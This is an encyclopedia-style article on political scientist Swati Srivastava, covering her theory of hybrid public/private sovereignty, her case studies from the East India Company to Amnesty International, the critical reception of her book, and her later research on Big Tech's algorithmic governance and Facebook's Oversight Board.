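# Swati Srivastava, political scientist of sovereignty and corporate power

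## Training, appointments and way of working

Swati Srivastava is a political scientist who studies private power in world politics, or what happens when companies, associations and charities take on work that people usually expect of governments. She is an associate professor at the University of Maryland, College Park, where she moved in the summer of 2026 after eight years at Purdue University. Her first book, *Hybrid Sovereignty in World Politics* (2022), covers the English East India Company, the security contractor Blackwater, the International Chamber of Commerce and Amnesty International. Her more recent writing is mostly about technology companies and AI. Throughout her work, she asks who is governing, and who answers for the result, when a private body fights a war, writes rules for trade or decides what people may publish.

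### The field and its terms

That question belongs to international relations (IR), the branch of political science that studies politics between and across states. Most IR starts from sovereignty, meaning supreme political authority over a community, which scholars usually attribute to the state alone. Who holds it matters. In the introduction to *Hybrid Sovereignty in World Politics* (2022), Srivastava points out that a sovereign state that claims self-defence can kill legally. Yet nobody can measure sovereignty. She writes that there are no "sovereignty bank balances" and that sovereignty rests on making claims successfully.

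A nonstate actor is a company, association, charity or other body that acts in world politics without being a state. Global governance is the making and enforcing of rules across borders by states, international organisations and nonstate actors.

IR theorists have long recognised nonstate actors but dispute how much standing to give them. Kenneth Waltz, the best-known realist theorist, defined international politics by its states, much as economists define a market by its firms. Neoliberal institutionalists, who stress the rules and organisations through which states cooperate, criticised that focus but still treated nonstate actors as intervening in dealings between states. Early research on global governance went further and credited private bodies with authority of their own, based on expertise, market position or moral standing, but did not call that authority political or sovereign.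 Srivastava groups these positions as versions of a "foundational myth" of IR, the belief that only public actors can be sovereign, and she challenges it in most of her work.

Srivastava uses constructivism, which explains world politics through shared ideas, norms and identities as well as material power. The approach spread through international relations in the 1990s, and two of its leading figures, Martha Finnemore and Alexander Wendt, look back on its rise in *When "Old" Constructivism Was New* (2024). Sovereignty suits this kind of explanation well. In *What Makes the World Hang Together* (1998), the political scientist John Ruggie treats sovereignty as a "social fact" like money, something that exists because people agree that it does. Depending on agreement makes neither one less powerful, but it allows a researcher to ask how people came to accept a trading company as a ruler and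 why they later stopped.

### Degrees and posts

Srivastava earned a bachelor's degree in political science and global studies from the University of California, Los Angeles, in 2008, and a master's in international relations from the University of Chicago in 2011. Her first book, *Hybrid Sovereignty in World Politics*, grew out of her Chicago thesis, and in its acknowledgments she calls Gary Herrigel, Anne Holthoefer and Michael Reese the "original shepherds" of its ideas. She completed a doctorate at Northwestern University in 2017. While there, she was affiliated with an institute for global studies and a centre for legal studies, according to the Berkman Klein Center, a Harvard research centre on the internet and society that she later joined.

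A fellowship from the Andrew W. Mellon Foundation and the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS) paid for the last year of the dissertation, 2016–17. The project changed its name around this time. The ACLS fellowship record lists it as *Configurations of Sovereignty*, with the subtitle "Public and Private Authority Negotiations in World Politics". Its abstract describes a study of how public and private authorities negotiate sovereignty, which uses the East India Company between 1650 and 1789 to make sense of Blackwater, the International Chamber of Commerce and Amnesty International, all called "contemporary sovereignty challengers". The word "negotiation" suggests that the two parties were already distinct. But the abstract also describes private actors and the state as creating sovereignty together and so obscuring who counts as public or private, which partly undercuts that distinction.

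In the finished dissertation, *Hybrid Sovereignty in World Politics*, Srivastava (2017) kept the same four cases but now described the challengers as co-producers. The dissertation argued that the indivisible sovereign state is "more fiction than reality", and that mixtures of public and private are foundational to sovereign politics, where other scholars had treated them as incidental. The 2022 book kept the title and the cases.

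According to her August 2026 CV, Srivastava declined a postdoctoral post at Duke University, on corporate rights and international law, for the year after her doctorate. She spent that year, 2017–18, as an assistant professor of global politics at Humboldt State University in California, and joined Purdue in 2018. Purdue funded a workshop on her book manuscript in the summer of 2019. The invited readers included Stephen Krasner and Hendrik Spruyt, who had both written on sovereignty and the state, and Deborah Avant, whose research on security contractors the book draws on and criticizes. Srivastava also founded a research lab on technology and politics at Purdue. The university promoted her to associate professor in 2023 and named her a University Faculty Scholar, a title for mid-career academics who are advancing quickly, in 2024.

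Srivastava's early recognition came largely from the Northeast branch of the International Studies Association (ISA), a scholarly society for the field. The branch gave her its paper prize in 2014, its award for the most promising first-book manuscript in 2018 and a roundtable for distinguished first books in 2024. For the 2018 award, Siba Grovogui, Michelle Jurkovich, Jennifer Mitzen and Jelena Subotic read the whole manuscript and, as Srivastava recalls, pushed for necessary revisions. She has sat on the branch's governing council since 2020 and was its president in 2024, so these honours mostly reflect the regard of colleagues who knew her and her work well. Publication is better evidence of how the wider field received her work. The peer-reviewed journal *International Organization* published her East India Company research in 2022, and *International Studies Quarterly* published her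 Amnesty research the same year.

By 2023 technology companies had become her main subject, and her affiliations since then reflect this. She spent 2023–24 at the Berkman Klein Center as a visiting scholar with its Institute for Rebooting Social Media, and has been a faculty associate of the centre since 2024. At New America, a think tank, she has led a working group of the Digital Futures Taskforce since 2023 and was also a fellow and non-resident scholar in 2025–26.

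In February 2026, the University of Maryland (2026) announced Srivastava as one of the first five core faculty of its Artificial Intelligence Interdisciplinary Institute (AIM). She is the only political scientist among them; the other four work on logic and law, medical imaging, computer vision, and the health effects of online life. She holds a joint post in the institute and the Department of Government and Politics. In August, the department's welcome page, the University of Maryland's *Meet GVPT's New Faculty Member* (2026), added that the lab had moved with her and that Cambridge University Press would publish a second book, on responsibility for the harms of AI.

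### Influences

In a 2024 interview with the website E-International Relations, Srivastava said that others had labelled her a constructivist before she knew what the word meant. She also said she would have left graduate school if she had not come across Alexander Wendt's work when she did. Wendt's *Social Theory of International Politics* (1999) is among the central texts of constructivism. In the acknowledgments of her own book, Srivastava says three books steered her toward the project: Wendt's, which made her feel less alone, and two novels, David Foster Wallace's *Infinite Jest* and Zadie Smith's *White Teeth*.

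Srivastava also criticizes Wendt. He held that states are still at the centre of the international system, and that faulting a theory of international politics for being state-centric makes no more sense than faulting a theory of forests for being "tree-centric". Srivastava quotes the line as an example of the foundational myth. So she took from Wendt a way of reasoning more than a conclusion. He argued that shared ideas shape what states want and take themselves to be. She applies the same reasoning to the state itself, and asks which ideas make one body count as public and another as private.

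Ian Hurd, a constructivist at Northwestern, was more directly involved in her training. Srivastava credits him with showing her how to read texts closely, and with influencing how she thinks about politics without imposing what to think. In the handbook chapter *Constructivism*, Hurd (2009) writes that constructivists disagree over state-centrism and over whether anarchy or authority better describes the international system. Srivastava takes a side in both disputes in her dissertation on companies and charities that exercise sovereign power, which suggests why the project suited him. Mary Dietz helped her with the concept of sovereign power, James Mahoney with organising the case material, and Bruce Carruthers with the archives.

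### What is constructed, and how firmly

Constructivists agree that much of world politics is socially constructed, but they agree less about what that involves. The word "constructed" can describe a norm that diplomats could drop next year or a category that has organised societies for centuries. Srivastava's main theoretical contribution outside her work on sovereignty, "Varieties of Social Construction", addresses this problem. The paper won the ISA–Northeast paper prize in 2014, while she was still a doctoral student, and appeared in 2020 as an analytical essay in the *International Studies Review*, one of the ISA's journals. She had also contributed a short piece, "W(h)ither Constructivism", to a 2017 symposium on newer theories that compete with constructivism.

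The introduction to the 2022 book shows how Srivastava handles that range in the case of sovereignty. A familiar objection to constructivism is that if people made sovereignty up, they could presumably remake it, yet it has been hard to change. She answers by separating what counts as sovereign from who counts as sovereign. What counts varies by period and place. Thomas Hobbes did not list sanitation among the marks of a sovereign, but people today increasingly regard it, along with schooling and public health, as a core duty of a state, and Scandinavia, China and the United States still divide up those duties differently. Who counts is much steadier, because the dominant stories about who may hold sovereign authority are still about the state, even as the list of functions changes.

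She compares sovereignty with race and capitalism. People contest the origins and meaning of racial categories, but the categories still sort them into unequal positions. Capitalism constantly changes on the surface, but its underlying structure is more stable. On her account, sovereignty is a structure made of ideas that both limits what actors can do and gives them capacities they would otherwise lack. For example, a government that others recognise as sovereign can do things in its own name that an equally armed company cannot.

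This seems a good reply to the charge that constructed things must be flimsy, but it doesn't explain why the stories about *who* last longer than the practices they describe. That is a historical question, and it needs evidence from periods when the answer was still unsettled. This partly explains why a theorist of this kind spends so much time in archives.

### "World-building"

Her method comes from the German sociologist Max Weber and what he called interpretive social science, which tries to explain what people do by the meaning it has for them. She told E-International Relations that she came to Weber through Patrick Thaddeus Jackson, an IR scholar who writes on the philosophy of social science, and through the wider ISA–Northeast circle. The second chapter of her book relies on Weber's ideal-type, a deliberately simplified sketch that a researcher compares with messy cases to see where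 they fit and where they depart from it. Jackson commented on a draft of that chapter.

Srivastava insists on datasets, though scholars who work this way often have little interest in them. She wants original evidence as well as original theory. For her, that evidence means "high-quality, systematic, data about global politics, often on understudied cases", and she calls this a "world-building" approach to research. In the same interview, she advises young scholars to read well beyond the IR canon, which helps with building theory, and to generate new data, which helps with building worlds. Her own reading included anthropology of the state, sociology of law, and literary criticism.

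*Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty* (2022) draws on the records of all 16,740 meetings held by the East India Company's directors and shareholders between 1678 and 1795. The directors met three times a week and the shareholders every quarter. The research was feasible only because the British Library had recently begun to let readers photograph the material. Srivastava used these records and other sources to build yearly series for the book, tracking how many sovereign functions each royal charter granted, how many directors also sat in Parliament, how often the state extracted forced loans, and when the Company went to war.

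The series that matters most for an interpretive scholar tracks how often the directors discussed the Company's sovereign rights in their meetings from 1750 to 1775. It comes closer than a count of the Company's wars to showing what the directors thought they were doing, and when they began to think it. The numbers serve as evidence for the interpretation and also make it easier to challenge, because a sceptic can go back to the minutes and count again. This is seldom possible with an argument that rests on a few well-chosen quotations.

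Srivastava has not applied the method equally to every case. Twelve of the book's sixteen figures are in the East India Company chapter. Two more chart American government contracting, one for Blackwater's federal contracts and one for the government's prime contracts overall. The chapters on the International Chamber of Commerce and Amnesty International have none, so their arguments depend far more on close reading of documents than on data that could be plotted. Even a complete run of minutes is limited to what the people in the room chose to write down. Srivastava took up a version of that problem before finishing the doctorate, in a 2016 newsletter article, "When the Archives are Silent", on how biases in archival research affect the way historians represent women in international history.

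## How states and private bodies share sovereign power

In *Hybrid Sovereignty in World Politics*, Srivastava draws on archival research to argue that people imagine sovereignty as something the state holds alone, but exercise it through mixtures of public and private bodies. She calls the combination hybrid sovereignty. She also makes the more practical argument that these mixtures differ and cause different kinds of trouble.

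### The ideal and the practice

Srivastava uses the term Idealized Sovereignty for the idea that sovereign authority is indivisible and belongs only to the public state. The French jurist Jean Bodin set out an early version in 1576. He reasoned that if a prince could share a power with his subjects, that power was not a mark of sovereignty, because two infinities cannot exist. Thomas Hobbes held a similar view. The historian Philip Stern, whom Srivastava cites, reads both men as proposing a way to end conflicts between competing authorities, since the Europe around them looked nothing like their doctrine. Hans Morgenthau, a founder of modern realism, still maintained in 1948 that sovereignty was indivisible.

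Lived Sovereignty is Srivastava's term for the practice in which states and nonstate actors carry out sovereign functions together. While the ideal of sovereignty concerns authority, or who has the right to rule, the practice concerns competence, or whether anyone can fight wars, organise markets or protect rights. Several parties can divide this work, and she argues that in doing it they become both public and private, much as a beach is both land and sea.

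Srivastava argues that the ideal of sovereignty and its practice depend on each other. Private bodies supply capacity, and the ideal determines whose use of that capacity counts as lawful. An Iraqi witness at one of the trials of Blackwater's guards described one side of this dependence: "Blackwater had power like Saddam Hussein. The power comes from the United States." Srivastava adds that American power also came from Blackwater. A traditional theorist could still treat the ideal as the truth and contractors as hired hands, and a sceptic could dismiss the ideal as a fiction and study only the practice. Srivastava told E-International Relations that either choice would do a disservice to the complexity of sovereignty.

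If states have always governed through others, the presence of a contractor is poor evidence that a state is in decline. People who ask whether companies are eroding sovereignty usually assume instead that the state once held all of it, so they count anything a company does as a loss. Hiring a company may in fact increase what a state can do. It may also damage the state's claim to be the only legitimate authority. A state could still decline, for example by losing abilities that no partner can replace.

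### Contracts, institutions and shadows

Srivastava sorts public/private hybridity into three ideal-types, according to how formal the dealings are and how much of them the public can see.

| Form | How the parties deal with each other | Main case | Typical problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractual | Formally and publicly, by contract | Blackwater | Responsibility spreads until nobody clearly bears it |
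| Institutional | Informally and partly in public, through networks | International Chamber of Commerce | Outsiders have no comparable access |
| Shadow | Informally and out of sight, through private bargains | Amnesty International | Exposure damages trust |

Blackwater began in 1997 as a weapons training facility, and during the Iraq war it held the State Department's largest contract for diplomatic security there. Srivastava (2022), in *Contracting American Wars through Blackwater*, argues that such contracts gave the United States a larger force but also limited oversight of it. By 2007 there were about 190,000 contractors and 160,000 soldiers in Iraq, though she warns that the numbers are hard to establish. In *FedExing National Security?*, an article for Inkstick magazine, she points out that governments do not count contractors as part of the official war effort, which makes a deployment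 politically easier to defend at home. She also sees a double standard in academics calling it state failure when security contractors multiply in Sierra Leone or Papua New Guinea.

The drawbacks of relying on private contractors became clear when they killed Iraqis. On Christmas Eve 2006, a drunken Blackwater contractor shot and killed a guard of the Iraqi vice president. The contractor lost his job, paid a $2,000 fine and went home without facing charges. The following September, Blackwater guards killed seventeen Iraqi civilians in Nisour Square, Baghdad. The resulting cases spanned three presidencies and included mistrials, appeals, retrials and pardons.

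Srivastava's evidence here comes largely from the American public record: contract spending, congressional investigations and officials' arguments over which functions are "inherently governmental". One episode in that record fits her typology poorly. After four Blackwater men died in Fallujah in 2004, a congressional committee took three years to establish whose contract they had been working under. It was a subcontract from Halliburton, which had denied this throughout, according to Inkstick. A contract that is formal but hidden has no obvious place in the typology, because across its three forms secrecy rises as formality falls.

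The International Chamber of Commerce, founded in 1919, is a federation of more than 8,000 companies and chambers of commerce in 130 countries. Its influence comes from access to the bodies that write trade rules, not from force. In *Institutionalizing Markets through the International Chamber of Commerce*, Srivastava (2022) traces how it defined issues, set agendas and made rules. The paper covers the International Trade Organization, a postwar plan that governments never carried out, the GATT trade agreement, the failed Multilateral Agreement on Investment, and the Chamber's own standards and arbitration. Governments gained help in organising markets across borders, and large companies gained a privileged position. Under bilateral investment treaties, for instance, companies can take governments to arbitration, but consumers cannot.

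This is her clearest case against the idea that the state is retreating. The Chamber needs governments with recognised authority, because its standing depends on theirs. Srivastava collected archival material for the book in Britain, France, the Netherlands and the United States, including minutes of 23,552 organisational meetings. But the evidence is harder to assess, because the Chamber chapter's one table lists rules and standards as the Chamber presents them, and a lobby has reasons to overstate its influence.

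Amnesty International is the least expected of the three, because its reputation rests on independence from governments. The political scientist Ann Marie Clark had concluded that within five years of its founding in 1961, Amnesty firmly refused to negotiate privately with governments or take their money. Srivastava read minutes and reports from 80 meetings of Amnesty's executive committee, along with interviews from an oral history project of 1983–85, and found that it had done a good deal of both. Srivastava reports in *Navigating NGO–Government Relations in Human Rights* that Amnesty relied on government and foundation money to get out of a severe financial crisis.

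In *Early Amnesty International and the Art of Foreign Relations*, Srivastava (2021) describes Amnesty's diplomacy in Greece after the military coup. Amnesty's representative made no progress with ministers in Athens in 1967. Amnesty then sent eleven Nordic parliamentarians, who met the chief ministers and talked to prisoners for more than two hours. Its reports on torture followed in early 1968, and Greece left the Council of Europe under pressure the next year.

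Amnesty held back in its dealings with the Soviet Union. In 1973 its chairman, Seán MacBride, met the Soviet justice minister and chief prosecutor in Moscow, and the committee decided to postpone releasing a damning report on Soviet psychiatric hospitals. It published the report two years later, after Soviet authorities detained members of Amnesty's Soviet group. Srivastava thinks the delay protected the group for a while. In 1976 Amnesty also declined to authorise a group in Spain that might have compromised its relations with the new government.

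Amnesty gave governments under scrutiny a private hearing and a chance to reform before any publicity. In return, it got access and could still threaten publicity later. In *Shadowing for Human Rights through Amnesty International*, Srivastava (2022) argues that Amnesty's chief sovereign accomplishment was organising scattered transnational publics into a global human rights polity. The archives are good evidence of the bargaining, but less convincing evidence that "sovereign" is the right word for the result. Amnesty keeps its papers closed for thirty years, so she could not test whether this bargaining lasted.

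### How the East India Company came to see itself as sovereign

Srivastava derived the three forms from the English East India Company between 1678 and 1780, when it negotiated charters with the Crown, cultivated Parliament and made secret deals. The Company is also her best case for how Lived Sovereignty can change the ideal.

In *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty*, Srivastava starts from what historians call layered sovereignty. Between about 1500 and 1800, European rulers commonly gave sovereign powers to captains, colonial governors and trading companies without settling who ranked above whom. This was practical because a voyage to Asia took about five months, and a company could pursue trade and conquest there without direct public finance. The English East India Company's founding charter of 1600 let it make laws and punish offenders. Later charters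 allowed it to raise its own forces and make peace with non-Christians (1661), gave it sovereignty over Bombay (1669) and let it mint money (1677).

All of this was a delegated privilege, at least formally. The Company's directors had larger ambitions early on, and in 1689 they wrote that revenue "must make us a nation in India". A few years earlier, the Company had sued Thomas Sandys for trading without its licence. The court ruled for the Company but held that its powers came from the king. It also cited the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius's view that long possession eventually gives a right.

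Bengal made the larger ambition realistic. Robert Clive won it for the Company in 1757, and in 1765 the Company took over the Mughals' right to collect taxes from ten million people, twice the population of England. At first Clive wanted to hide the change. When the Company agreed with its Dutch rival to restore Mir Jafar as nawab, or ruler, Clive told the directors that Mir Jafar would be a useful cover, because European traders might refuse to recognise the Company. But by 1769 he was telling Parliament, without mentioning any grant from the Crown, that the Company were "sovereigns of a rich, populous, fruitful country" with an army of fifty thousand.

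Srivastava's explanation is that "war awakens sovereigns". The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that war makes states because armies need taxes and taxes need officials, and she adds that peace talks matter too. To divide territory or recognise a ruler, the Company's men had to justify their right to do so, and after doing this repeatedly they began to think of the right as their own. The minutes from 1769 show how far this went. The Crown wanted a naval commander to have a vote on the Company's councils in India, and the directors considered "the powers it may be proper for the company to give the crown". They refused a general vote on war and peace, and offered a share in deliberations only when the king's own forces were involved.

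Her count of the directors' discussions of sovereign rights supports this, with some complications. Discussion rose around settlements with the French and Dutch companies, and again after the tax grant of 1765. But one rise concerned the Levant Company, another English trading company, which suggests that the count also included ordinary commercial disputes. Discussion peaked in 1773, when Parliament moved to regulate the Company, so some of it was probably a reaction to Parliament rather than a cause of Parliament's alarm. Clive's speeches came earlier, which supports her argument.

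Srivastava has said that Britain tolerated the arrangement for over 125 years. The article counts from the Peace of Westphalia in 1648, the traditional birth date of the sovereign state, to the regulation of 1773. A long public argument, which began over money, ended the tolerance. In 1767 the directors claimed that the public had no share in Bengal's taxes. They bought off a parliamentary inquiry by promising £400,000 a year, then ran into a financial crisis and could not pay. Lord North, the prime minister, offered a £1.5 million bailout in return for oversight. The directors had defended their "rights, privileges, and inheritances" when they petitioned Parliament in 1698, but now they spoke only of rights. Parliament resolved that the Company's territory, army and treaties belonged to the state, and the directors replied that they would rather refuse the money.

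North avoided a final answer because Indian revenue reached Britain through the Company's monopoly. An act of 1784 went further, placing six government commissioners alongside the directors and forbidding schemes of conquest. Warren Hastings, the governor-general, kept authorising wars, and from 1788 he stood trial before the House of Lords. The statesman Edmund Burke, who had once defended the Company, led the prosecution. He read out Hastings's claim that the Company's rights over Benares came from Mughal law and custom, not from any British act. Burke answered that Parliament had never delegated absolute power, and that no country had ever meant to. This was close to Bodin's doctrine. The Lords acquitted Hastings in 1795, but the trial had put the Company's conduct before Parliament and the public for seven years. Britain took over direct rule of India in 1858.

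Earlier scholars mostly explained the Company's loss of power by its misrule. Srivastava accepts that, but adds that British politicians could no longer leave sovereignty vague once a company in London claimed it as a right. In answering the claim, they turned an old theory of indivisible authority into a working principle. She ranks the episode with the loss of the American colonies as a source of the modern idea of sovereignty. That is a large claim, and the two influences are hard to separate because the American crisis had many of the same politicians arguing about the same question in the same years. The minutes are also less useful for the end of the episode, since the directors barely mentioned the trial while it lasted. An online appendix to *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty* suggests several reasons, including that Burke's side could read the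 minutes, so the directors may have kept their strategy out of them.

### Reviewers, and what could prove the theory wrong

The fullest criticism came from Joel Ng (2023), of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, in the journal *Perspectives on Politics*. Ng praised the range of methods and cases but thought the book too loose about what makes a function sovereign, and asked for necessary and sufficient conditions. He questioned whether Amnesty was really trying to exercise sovereign power. He also noted that all four bodies did their sovereign work across borders, and wondered whether hybridity occurs mainly offshore. If it does, the cases are a weak basis for the book's closing remarks on social media companies, which affect politics inside the states where they operate. He would have liked a case in which a state hired a private body for a traditional sovereign task at home.

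Ng also complained that the book passes over the Indian uprising of 1857, after which the Company lost its remaining powers, even though the uprising would have shown how poor performance destroys legitimacy. Ng further objected that the book leaves out the debate in political theory over what states ought to do, which readers need to judge whether privatisation is worrying.

In her *Response to Joel Ng's Review of Hybrid Sovereignty in World Politics (2023)*, Srivastava agrees that she under-specified sovereign functions and says she did so on purpose. She looks for competence in violence, markets and rights because people disagree about how to govern each. She chose transnational bodies because they operate outside the usual territorial claims, where it is least clear how power becomes authority. This is a fair defence of the selection, but it partly concedes Ng's point, since transnational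 cases cannot show how common hybridity is within a state. She does not address 1857, and she leaves the conditions under which hybrid sovereignty thrives to future research.

The international lawyer Jan Klabbers, in the *European Journal of International Law*, called the book compulsory reading for anyone interested in sovereignty. He noted that Srivastava does not ask a lawyer's questions about competences, governance structures or accountability. Accountability is a major theme of the Blackwater chapter, but Srivastava probably approaches it with a different purpose. Srivastava shows how responsibility gets lost between a government and its contractors, whereas a lawyer would want to know which court can try the guard and under which law.

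Much of the theory is descriptive. Weber's ideal-types are tools for comparison, and Srivastava judges hers by their usefulness, so a badly fitting case does not refute them. Her broadest claim, that all interesting actors in the international system reflect public/private hybridity, is harder to defend. If every actor is hybrid, hybridity cannot explain why one state succeeds and another fails. The claim is harder still to defend because she chose the "most important" case for each form knowing that it fitted.

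Some of Srivastava's claims are easier to test. A state that took back its contractors' work at similar cost, with no loss of reach, would be evidence against her claim that hybridity is integral to sovereign power. Her argument about the English East India Company is the most testable, because it gives a cause and an order of events. The Dutch East India Company, which began with closer ties to its state, would make a good comparison. If its directors fought similar wars and negotiated similar treaties but still treated their power as borrowed, then peacemaking alone does not lead a company to see itself as sovereign, and the English company's early distance from the state would explain more than Srivastava allows.

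## The turn to Big Tech and rule by algorithm

Srivastava became interested in technology companies while writing the conclusion to her book on much older organisations. She told E-International Relations that she had wondered, "who is the East India Company of today?" Facebook was in the headlines because Cambridge Analytica, a voter-profiling firm that had worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, had obtained 87 million users' private data without permission. Google was the main target of a new literature on surveillance capitalism, the scholar Shoshana Zuboff's name for a business model in which companies turn people's experience into data and profit from predicting what they will do.

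In the interview Srivastava says that these companies, like the East India Company, have global reach, extract resources, deal unequally with the global South, govern unwillingly and answer to no electorate. The point about unwillingness fits Facebook better than the Company, whose directors ended up defending their power in India as a right. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder, has admitted that nobody gave his firm the authority to define acceptable speech for billions of people.

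She also sees differences, mainly in how the companies treat states and users. They present themselves to users as defenders of free expression against governments, while their moderation systems restrict what those users can say. Her book in progress, *Digital Orders*, is meant to set out the full comparison.

### The lab and the courses

Srivastava's research lab at Purdue dates from 2019. In 2021 she called it "Big Tech and Political Responsibility", and it is now the International Politics and Responsible Tech (iPART) Lab. The National Endowment for the Humanities and several internal Purdue grants supported it. Her CV lists 26 Purdue undergraduates she mentored in the lab.

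Purdue University lists four projects for the lab. The lab has used news data to build a dataset of over 4,000 incidents of social and political harm involving Facebook since the company's founding in 2004. It tracks more than 1,000 regulatory activities worldwide on privacy and online content. It has also collected public-interest reports and disclosures from the 18 largest online platforms, and it gathers data on how large companies interpret their duties when they assess their own effects on human rights.

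Srivastava also sought original data in the East India Company's minutes, but news reports are a less even record. A harm that no journalist noticed will not appear in the dataset, and Srivastava stresses that most of Facebook's users live in countries such as India, the Philippines and Vietnam, whose complaints the company has often neglected. The count is probably better evidence of what kinds of harm occur than of where they are most common.

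The lab is now at the University of Maryland and covers disclosures from both AI labs and platforms, as well as harms associated with technology companies generally.

Srivastava's teaching moved in the same direction. In spring 2019 she first taught a Purdue course called "Technology, Great Power, and Its Responsibilities". In 2023 she developed a short online credential on the global regulation of AI. She added a graduate seminar on the governance of technology, data and AI in autumn 2024, and taught an online version in 2025 and 2026 that was also open to advanced undergraduates.

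### How algorithms govern

Srivastava set out her research programme in *Algorithmic Governance and the International Politics of Big Tech*, which *Perspectives on Politics* published online in 2021 and in print in 2023. It is a short article meant to set an agenda for international relations scholars, and it draws mostly on other people's research. She uses "Big Tech" to mean Google, Amazon, Facebook and Apple, and "algorithmic governance" to mean ordering society by deferring to automated classification and prediction.

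An algorithm is a set of computational rules. Programmers once wrote all the rules, but in machine learning a program derives its own from a large body of data. Srivastava uses handwriting as an example in *The Algorithms Are Thinking About You Right Now* (2022), a glossary for the magazine *Humanities*. A program can learn from images of handwriting that people have labelled, or it can group unlabelled images by patterns it finds.

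Classification algorithms sort people in a similar way. They compare records of what someone has done with patterns in other records, then assign the person to a category, such as a credit risk, a possible extremist or someone likely to click on an advertisement. A lender, a border agency or a website then acts on the category. The data can be so detailed that a lender that works through a phone app may consider how much battery charge an applicant's phone has left.

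A category can also be hard to escape. Srivastava cites Kjerstin Thorson and colleagues, who studied archived Facebook profiles and found that people see political posts partly because the system has inferred from their and their friends' behaviour that they are interested in politics. People classed as uninterested see less political content, so they have fewer chances to show that they have changed. Srivastava borrows Zuboff's word "herding" for this kind of rule, in which a company, without forbidding anything, arranges people's surroundings to make some actions more likely than others.

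Srivastava compares algorithms with maps, which also made populations easier for rulers to see and govern. But algorithms work faster and on a far larger scale, and they can follow rules that no person wrote. Governments use them as tools, for instance to allocate welfare or secure borders. She argues that algorithms also become authorities once people rely on their predictions to choose an employee or a romantic partner.

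The article covers many harms. Amazon trained a recruitment algorithm on ten years of résumés from men, and it marked down applications that mentioned women's colleges. Companies also have a constant incentive to watch people more closely, because more data can improve their predictions. Facebook's "Like" and "Share" buttons track visitors on more than ten million websites, including visitors who have no Facebook account. Srivastava gives inconsistent figures for how many of the thousand most-visited sites have these buttons, with two-thirds in the article but "more than one third" in the glossary.

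Srivastava's evidence is stronger on the reach of propaganda than on its influence. In the 2016 American election, a Russian firm's Facebook pages and advertisements reached more than 126 million Americans, and 62,000 of them, about one in 2,000, pledged to attend rallies. These figures show that an outsider could use Facebook's ranking system to put propaganda in front of a large part of the electorate, but they are weak evidence of how many votes it changed.

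### Authority that nobody delegated

Private authority exists when nonstate actors make rules that others accept. States sometimes delegate it, as the United States did when it hired Blackwater. Otherwise a private body has to propose a way of governing and persuade people to accept it, which the political scientist Jessica Green calls entrepreneurial authority. Amnesty International did this for human rights, and the International Organization for Standardization does it for technical standards.

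Srivastava puts Big Tech in this second group. Facebook took eighteen months to make its first permanent hire for content moderation, and its early standards amounted to little more than opposing Hitler and requiring people to wear trousers. The standards later grew to more than 10,000 words. Facebook and YouTube built private bureaucracies to apply their rules, and users had no representation in writing or applying them.

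Such rules count as legitimate only if people believe they ought to obey them, a definition Srivastava takes from Ian Hurd, who helped train her at Northwestern. She combines it with a distinction from the political scientists Sarah Stroup and Wendy Wong. A body may be "an authority" because others trust its expertise, or "in authority" because a state has delegated power to it or the governed have consented.

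In Srivastava's account, Big Tech fails both tests. Facebook is not an expert on regulating speech, let alone in every country where it operates, and Zuckerberg has said that its core job of building products is "quite different from the work of governing a community". Nobody asked the company to govern, and people who do not consent cannot easily do without it.

Srivastava argues that obedience counts as recognition only when people accept a rule as their own, which they can hardly do when an algorithm applies the rule without their knowledge. This is her answer to the objection that users consent when they sign up and may leave when they like. She cites welfare claimants who could not find out how an AI system had reduced their benefits. The agencies that bought such software often knew no more than the claimants did.

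Even the designers of a machine-learning system may be unable to say why it produced a particular result. This weakens the popular proposal that companies assess their own effects on human rights, because a company cannot fully account for a decision that its engineers do not understand.

Opacity also lets the companies argue that they should supervise themselves, since nobody else has the knowledge to do it. In 2014 the European Court of Justice recognised a "right to be forgotten" that let people have embarrassing search results delinked. But the court accepted that only Google could enforce the right. Google then influenced the public debate over what the right meant, partly by promoting itself as a "truth engine".

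All this is more convincing for ranking and prediction than for written rules. Users may never find out that their posts rank lower in other people's feeds, whereas they can notice when a post disappears under a published standard and argue about it.

It is also unclear why Big Tech's rules should be called private authority if private authority is rulemaking that others accept and users have not really accepted these rules. Srivastava recognizes this problem and asks whether the companies' rule is closer to coercion, but she leaves the question to later research.

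### Working with states and against them

Srivastava sorts the dealings between states and Big Tech into interdependence, circumvention and curtailment. In interdependence, states come to rely on the companies' systems. Amazon reportedly had more than 2,000 partnerships that let American law enforcement agencies use data from its Ring video doorbells. This access gives governments a reason not to restrict corporate surveillance.

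Circumvention is her term for companies pushing back when a state overreaches. Her examples include Project Maven, a 2017 contract under which Google was to help the Pentagon search drone video for enemy combatants. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter of protest. Google ended the contract and published principles that ruled out work on weapons or on surveillance that violates international norms. The example is weaker now because Google dropped both commitments in February 2025. Employees had pushed the company into making them, but no outside body could enforce them.

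States restrict Big Tech mainly through laws on competition, privacy and speech. After the Cambridge Analytica scandal, the US Federal Trade Commission fined Facebook $5 billion, the agency's largest penalty for a privacy violation. The European Union's data protection law, in force since 2018, allows fines of up to 4 per cent of a company's global revenue.

In a video essay for the Social Science Research Council's MediaWell project, Srivastava describes how platforms' policies were diverging between the United States and the European Union in 2025. Meta, Facebook's parent company, announced an end to third-party fact-checking in the United States and said it would rely less on AI to find violating content, while the European Commission was pressing large platforms for more assessments of the risks they create. This split between two rich markets complicated a long-standing pattern of platforms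 paying less attention to regulators in poorer countries.

Scholars have often expected a "Brussels Effect", in which companies adopt strict European rules everywhere because one policy is cheaper than many. Srivastava thinks this effect may weaken if the US government protects American platforms from European regulators, since a company might then treat fines as a cost of doing business, but she regards the outcome as uncertain. She also does not want European-style regulation everywhere, because a government without European-style democracy could abuse it.

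This fits awkwardly into the 2021 scheme, which describes relations between a company and a single state. Here one state shields a company from another state. A firm may work with its home government and resist a foreign one in the same dispute, so a useful classification would have to specify which state is on each side.

### The Oversight Board

The Oversight Board is Facebook's attempt to solve the problem of legitimacy. Since October 2020 this panel of outside experts has reviewed the company's decisions to remove posts or leave them up. Srivastava's 2021 article describes a board of 40 people, including a former Danish prime minister, human rights lawyers, journalists and a Nobel laureate. It worked in 18 languages, three times as many as the United Nations. But for the first seven months users could appeal only against removals, which largely kept the Board from reviewing misinformation.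 Users could not challenge advertising or algorithms at all. The Board had issued 18 decisions, while about 200,000 posts became eligible for appeal every day.
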